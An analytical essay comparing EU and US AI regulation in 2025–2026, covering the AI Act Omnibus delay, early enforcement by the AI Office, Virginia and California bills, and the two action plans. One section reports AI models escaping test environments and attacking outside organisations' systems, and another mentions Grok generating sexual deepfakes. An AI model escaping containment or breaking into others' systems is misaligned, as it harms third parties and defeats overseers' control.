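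CEPA, a Washington think tank that studies transatlantic relations, had expected both sets of rules to slip by 12 to 24 months. In a summer 2025 article, it asked whether Europe was feeling a "Washington effect", but most of the pressure it described was European. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, had called the rules "confusing" and was the first EU leader to ask for a pause. A Czech deputy minister said companies needed more time. Denmark's digital minister, Caroline Stage Olsen, wanted the Commission's simplification plans to cover the AI Act and the DSA (Kroet, 2025, *EU should simplify its AI Act and digital rulebook, says Danish minister*).

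Companies could not yet rely on the technical standards because they were late. The European AI Forum, which represents European AI start-ups, warned in its *Digital Omnibus Simplification Package* (2025) that companies would have only a couple of months to apply the standards, even if they arrived in the first half of 2026. Several countries had also not yet appointed the authorities that would enforce the rules. The European Parliament and Council gave both delays as reasons for the amendments in the final law.

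The missing standards were a real problem that would have existed under any American president, even if a law's official reasons are not always the real ones. The competitiveness agenda also came before Trump's return. Lazaro Cabrera (2025) pointed out in *Europe’s Deregulatory Turn Puts the AI Act at Risk* that Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, had named the Act as a burden on technology companies in his September 2024 report on Europe's economy. That report came out two months before Trump won the election.

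A day after the deal was reached, Caroli (2026), in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*, traced the Omnibus to the Draghi report and demands from industry. She wrote that the original deadline was widely considered unworkable because the standards were unfinished. She did not mention American pressure. She had spent much of the previous year in Washington and had blamed the administration for part of the Code's delay, so she would probably have mentioned such pressure if she had thought it important here.

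Caroli was interested in the pressure Germany put on other member states. The Parliament wanted to exempt AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, toys and machinery, arguing that other safety laws already covered them. Most governments disagreed. Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, then personally lobbied them and the Commission, against his coalition partner's wishes, and won over France and Italy.

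Only machinery, one of twelve sectors, left the AI Act's framework, and the Commission must write equivalent AI requirements for it by August 2028. Caroli thought a wider exemption would have left companies facing legal uncertainty while the EU rewrote each sector's law. She called the process "a qualified success" because the changes were fairly limited and arrived in time. This is compatible with her opposition to a delay in 2025, because she was then mainly defending the model rules, for which the Code was ready.

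The Omnibus also tightened the Act in places. The Parliament and the member states added a ban on AI tools that create non-consensual intimate images after Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's xAI, generated millions of sexual deepfakes. The Commission had not proposed this ban. The law also gave the AI Office a larger role in enforcement. The EU is unlikely to have made either change mainly to please Washington.

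American influence may still have worked indirectly. Verfassungsblog's *European AI FOMO* (2026) attributes much of the Commission's deregulation to a fear of missing out on AI. Europeans had that fear largely because American companies were far ahead, and the fear would have pushed them towards lighter rules even if Trump had never threatened a tariff.

### The first enforcement test

The Omnibus left the duties on general-purpose models in place. When the AI Office gained the power to enforce those duties in August 2026, the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

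It faced a difficult case almost immediately. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In September Google said that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

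OpenAI and Anthropic gave the AI Office some documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Virkkunen said in October that the Office's first requests had gone to developers of the most advanced models around the world. They covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) notes that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, whether any had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

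Both companies had signed the Code. Signing may have earned them some trust, but they still faced formal questions after their models broke into other organisations' computers.

It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. Lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption, which Sioli had mentioned to reassure Caroli's American audience, protects the companies because the models escaped during tests. The Commission could reply that a test in which a model attacks outsiders is a failure to reduce risk under Article 55. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the Act's strictest duties would not apply during some of the most dangerous moments in a model's development.

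On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarised a Bloomberg report that formal investigations of both companies could open that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson would say only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

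## Whether European and American AI rules are moving apart

American AI rules were changing during the same period, and some Republicans feared that they were coming to resemble Europe's. Caroli rejected this in April 2025, telling Miller that people were saying "oh my God, we are importing the EU AI Act to America" but "it's really not the case". She called the resemblance between the Act and bills in states such as Virginia and Connecticut superficial. A year later she described an emerging consensus on how to regulate the most advanced models. The two views are mostly compatible because they concern different kinds of law, but the consensus looks shallower by the standards she applied to the state bills.

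### The Virginia bill

Virginia's House Bill 2094 covered AI that helps make a "consequential decision" about someone, such as whether they get a job or an apartment. It would have been the second broad state AI law, after Colorado's 2024 law. The R Street Institute complained that the bill built on Europe's "failed regulatory model". Caroli examined that claim in *After the Virginia AI Bill Was Vetoed* (CSIS, 2025).

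Caroli found some obvious borrowing from EU law in the bill. It used the same four conditions as the AI Act to decide when a system is not high-risk, for example when the system only performs a narrow procedural task. Its rule on marking AI-generated content had exceptions very similar to those in the Act, and she thought the drafters had "cribbed" it. The idea of a consequential decision also resembled an article of the GDPR, a law Vance had just attacked in Paris.

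Most of this borrowing helped business. Virginia, for instance, copied the presumption of conformity and made it more generous, letting a company meet most of the bill's main requirements by following an existing industry standard. One of the standards the bill named, ISO/IEC 42001, would cover at most part of a single duty under the AI Act.

The duties were very different. Under the AI Act, each hiring tool a company sells has to meet nine requirements, and the company has ten further obligations. The Virginia bill regulated the company rather than how it built each tool, and Caroli counted only two obligations for developers.

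The bill was stricter than the Act in two ways. An employer using the tool would have had to let rejected applicants appeal, which the Act does not require. The bill also left autonomy out of its definition of an AI system, so it might have covered decades-old software that the Act excludes. Caroli recommended that other states fix the definition.

Virginia could have fined a company at most $10,000 for an intentional violation. Caroli compared this with the Act's €15 million, although the Act's limit can be far higher for a large company. The Act allows a fine of about $300 million against a company with $10 billion in revenue, and Virginia would have had to prove 30,000 intentional violations to collect that much. It seems fair to call the resemblance "superficial", at least in duties and penalties.

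Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed the bill on 24 March 2025. Caroli attributed this to the state's "Republican majority" and the deregulatory mood under Trump. Youngkin is a Republican, but Democrats controlled both chambers of the legislature that passed the bill. According to *Patchwork 2.0*, a guide by the law firm Wyrick, he said existing laws already protected consumers and the bill would burden small firms without compliance departments. Caroli's own analysis gives this some support. She warned that the bill put more duties on the users of AI than on its developers, and asked readers to imagine a public school trying to implement a fifty-page technical standard.

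Connecticut's similar bill failed too, according to Kiowa County Press' *California v. Colorado*. On 29 May 2026, Connecticut enacted a different law with targeted requirements for several uses of AI. Two weeks earlier, Colorado had repealed and rewritten its 2024 act, the American law most like the EU's high-risk rules. A law firm's alert, *Connecticut Enacts AI Framework While Colorado Scales Back Landmark AI Law* (2026), covers both.

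The EU agreed to postpone its own high-risk rules in the same month, so both sides were retreating from broad regulation of automated decisions. But Caroli noted that the postponement did not change the substance of the Act's core requirements. She expected more disruption from the Data Omnibus, a separate proposal that would narrow the GDPR's definition of personal data and recognise AI training as a legitimate reason for processing it. These changes would bring European data law somewhat closer to what American companies want.

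### What Caroli means by convergence

Transcend, a company that sells privacy-compliance software, advertised a video interview with Caroli as revealing the AI Act's "surprising convergence with U.S. AI policy". The wording is Transcend's, not Caroli's, and the company had an incentive to make the interview sound surprising.

*Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) is a much better source. Caroli wrote this CSIS report with Aalok Mehta, who directs the Wadhwani AI Center, and it covers events up to June 2026. By then she had returned to the European Parliament as a political adviser to the Socialists and Democrats, though she and Mehta wrote in a personal capacity.

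Caroli and Mehta compared nine frameworks for frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. The nine were six state bills, the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, the Seoul commitments and a proposal by Anthropic. All nine call on developers to write a safety framework, publish at least a version of it, assess their models' risks and reduce them. They described this as convergence on how to govern a model.

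Caroli and Mehta found much less agreement on which models and risks to govern. The state bills focus on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and serious crimes committed with little human control, and most also cover loss of control over AI. The EU's Code also includes large-scale manipulation and risks to fundamental rights. They wrote that the two sides "remain fundamentally distant" on what frontier AI is and what risks it can introduce.

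They also denied that the EU had exported its rules through the "Brussels effect", the legal scholar Anu Bradford's term for the spread of European standards abroad. They argued that the first influential document was American. President Biden's 2023 executive order set a threshold for computing power that most state bills still use, and it became a benchmark for the AI Act's negotiators. Many of the same people then worked on rules on both sides of the Atlantic. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, supported California's SB 1047 and, shortly after the governor vetoed it, began chairing a working group on the EU's Code.

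Caroli was one of those negotiators, so she is well placed to say what they used as a benchmark. But she and Mehta were addressing Washington, where opponents had attacked the Virginia bill as European, so they had a practical reason to say that the state rules were not imported from Europe. Other Europeans also doubt the Brussels effect. A speaker named Jungherr jokingly called it "Brussels fan fiction", according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's conference report *How Wide is the Atlantic?* (2026).

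SB 1047 is good evidence for their account. It would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely and put duties on the companies that supply computing power. European legislators never considered either idea. Caroli and Mehta wrote that the bill would probably never have been introduced in Europe.

Caroli denied in both years that America was importing European law, though in 2025 she was writing about laws on particular uses of AI and in 2026 about laws on the models themselves. But she had dismissed the similarities in Virginia's bill because it had few duties and weak fines. California's SB 53, which replaced SB 1047, mostly requires disclosure, and its fines stop at $1 million per violation, according to Longterm Wiki's *SB 53*. By the same reasoning, shared concepts should not count for very much in California either. Caroli and Mehta partly concede this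 when they call the most widely accepted measures the "minimum common denominator".

### Two action plans

The Commission published its AI Continent Action Plan in April 2025, and the Trump administration published America's AI Action Plan in July. In her CSIS interview that August, Caroli said one could see both similarities and differences between them. Sioli argued that they had "many, many similarities" and said both encourage open-source AI, adoption by public authorities, training for workers, AI in science and testing before products reach the market. Caroli did not endorse that view in her reply, saying that it was interesting to hear Sioli's opinion.

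Caroli's analysis of the European plan, CSIS's *The EU AI Continent Action Plan* (2025), makes some of these similarities look weaker. She had expected more on open source, because von der Leyen had praised Europe's "open innovation" in Paris, but the plan mentioned open source only briefly. She also doubted the funding, because the Commission and member states had so far committed only €7 billion of the €200 billion of investment the EU had advertised.

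Both governments want much more computing power. Sioli said European start-ups and researchers can use public supercomputers for free, while private companies would run most of the planned gigafactories. The American approach relies more on making it easier for companies to build. Kirti Gupta explained in CSIS's *Experts React* (2025) that an executive order issued with the US plan offered federal land, loans and tax breaks to data centre projects with at least $500 million in private capital. On skills, the US plan promised money to retrain displaced workers. The European plan also included measures to attract talent from abroad, which Caroli thought were aimed at researchers considering leaving the United States.

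Chhangani and Kumar, in *What drives the divide in transatlantic AI strategy?*, describe broadly similar European and US objectives and a growing dispute over how to achieve them. But the objectives conflict on one important point, Europe's dependence on foreign technology. The European plan aims to reduce dependence on foreign chips and cloud computing. Caroli read the language on chips as a response to the United States becoming an "increasingly unreliable" supplier. According to Calcara and Meyers (2026), in *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security*, the US plan aims to export American AI, from chips to applications, and reflects the view that foreign reliance on it protects US security.

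The plans also treat regulation differently. The American plan recommends limiting federal AI funding for states whose rules might make that funding less effective. The European plan offers companies a help desk for complying with the AI Act. Caroli noticed that a leaked draft had mentioned minimising the compliance burden, while in the final version the Commission promised only to make compliance easier. She suggested that the Commission might be saving its concessions for the tariff negotiations, which would mean that American pressure had briefly delayed the simplification Washington wanted.

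Sioli gave a better example of practical cooperation. The government institutes that test advanced AI, including the American one, had recently met in Canada and were still testing models together, for instance in different languages. Caroli found this "reassuring". Joint testing helps both sides measure risks in similar ways, but they can still reach different conclusions about what companies must do.

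Wider cooperation looks unlikely. Calcara and Meyers concluded that a grand agreement on AI was unfeasible for now, partly because US policy on chip exports kept changing. The EU has not joined Pax Silica, the American initiative to stop China from controlling parts of the AI supply chain, although Sweden and Greece have.

### Washington's new guardrails

The Trump administration became more worried about advanced AI in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. Kevin Hassett, Trump's economic adviser, said the White House was studying an order that would keep such models from the public until they had been "proven safe". The June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up only a voluntary scheme. Officials may get access to a new model for up to 30 days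 before release, according to Axios' *EU tech chief* (2026), and the White House does not plan to publish the framework.

On 12 June the government went further, using export controls to block foreigners' access to Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. In the same period the American testing institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Caroli and Mehta's report for CSIS. The evaluations are meant to show what a model can do and how it might affect national security.

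The states have gone further in passing binding laws. California's SB 53 was the first enforceable American framework for the most advanced models (Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?*), and New York followed with its RAISE Act. On 6 July 2026 Illinois signed a law that makes it the only American jurisdiction to require independent safety audits (GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026)).

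Congress might replace these laws. In June, OpenAI proposed that Congress write recent and pending state rules into federal law, an approach the company called "reverse federalism" (Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). That week, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft, the Great American AI Act, with similar duties for frontier developers and a three-year block on state laws about AI development. Caroli and Mehta saw the draft as perhaps the clearest sign yet of convergence within the United States. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework proposed so far but thought it would do more harm than good because it would override so much state law.

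Virkkunen has made a broader claim for convergence. At a G20 innovation summit in North Carolina, she told Axios that American safeguards often come through court cases but reflect "very similar concerns". Axios also reported her as saying that the US was ending up with many of the same guardrails, which goes further than the words it quoted. Similar concerns don't necessarily lead to similar rules. She also had a reason to play down the difference, because the American hosts were using the summit to warn other countries against Europe's approach. Musk, asked what foreign governments should do, complained that new things are "default illegal" in the EU.

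This use of the G20 was disappointing for anyone who had hoped for a truce. A year earlier, CEPA's *How America First AI Holds an Open Hand to Europe* had welcomed the US plan's instruction to work on AI standards and governance through the UN, the G7 and the G20. The administration did work through the G20, but it did so to argue against European rules. It had also refused to sign the Paris declaration in 2025.

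Virkkunen's best evidence was that the EU is developing its own framework for pre-deployment testing and discussing it with G7 partners. If the EU adopts one, it will move towards something Washington already does. State lawmakers may also be easier partners than the White House. In December 2025 a bipartisan group from Utah, Virginia and Massachusetts visited Paris and Brussels. GMF's *Beyond "US Innovates, Europe Regulates"* identified child safety and bans on the most dangerous uses of AI as the clearest common ground.

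### The two systems compared

The table compares the EU's rules for models with systemic risk, California's law and the federal measures. The incident deadlines and outside evaluations in the European column come from the Code of Practice.

| | EU | California SB 53 | Federal measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Models above 10²⁵ operations, and others the Commission designates | Models above 10²⁶ operations whose developer has over $500 million in revenue | Companies that agree to take part |
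| What they must disclose | Training-data summary, safety framework, serious incidents within 2 to 15 days | Safety framework, incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger | A model before release, to officials |
| Who checks | AI Office; outside evaluators, with exceptions | State attorney general | Government testers |
| What happens on refusal | Fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | Fine of up to $1 million per violation | No set penalty |

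Caroli and Mehta cited estimates from May 2026 that put three models, from xAI and OpenAI, above California's computing-power threshold and about fifteen more above only the EU's. The estimates included no models from Anthropic or Google, so the real number was probably higher. As developers use more computing power, more of the leading models will pass both thresholds. The difference in coverage will then matter mainly for smaller developers, which California exempts and the EU can designate.

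The state laws come closest to the EU's on **disclosure**. California gives a developer 24 hours to report an imminent threat to life, while the EU's Code allows ten days to report a death. But the EU's reporting rules also cover violations of fundamental rights and damage to property or the environment. The federal scheme gives information to officials but little to the public.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, warned in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions to discover violations. The EU's AI Office can investigate for itself, but its model evaluation unit was small when enforcement began, and Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, noted growing doubts about whether European regulators have enough resources. Illinois is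 stricter than the EU on one point, because its audits are mandatory while the AI Act leaves outside evaluation optional. The Code requires outside evaluation but lets a developer skip it if the model is similar to one already considered safe, or if no suitable expert is available.

A company can decline to sign the EU's Code, as Meta did, but it must still comply with the Act. An American company can legally decline a federal review, though in practice it may have less choice. Altman told Axios that the government's review of OpenAI's Astra model was voluntary, "but we of course did it". Since June, any developer knows that the government can use export controls against a model that worries it.

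That gives Washington more power over a model than its voluntary measures suggest, but the American system is still not much like the European one. Under the AI Act, a company knows in advance what it must do and how large the fine could be. The White House has kept its review framework private, and the June controls protected national security by shutting out foreigners, including Europeans. Caroli and Mehta also worried about relying on companies' goodwill. They approved of Anthropic's decision to hold Mythos back, but pointed out that no authority could have forced the company to do so and that another company might have released the model.
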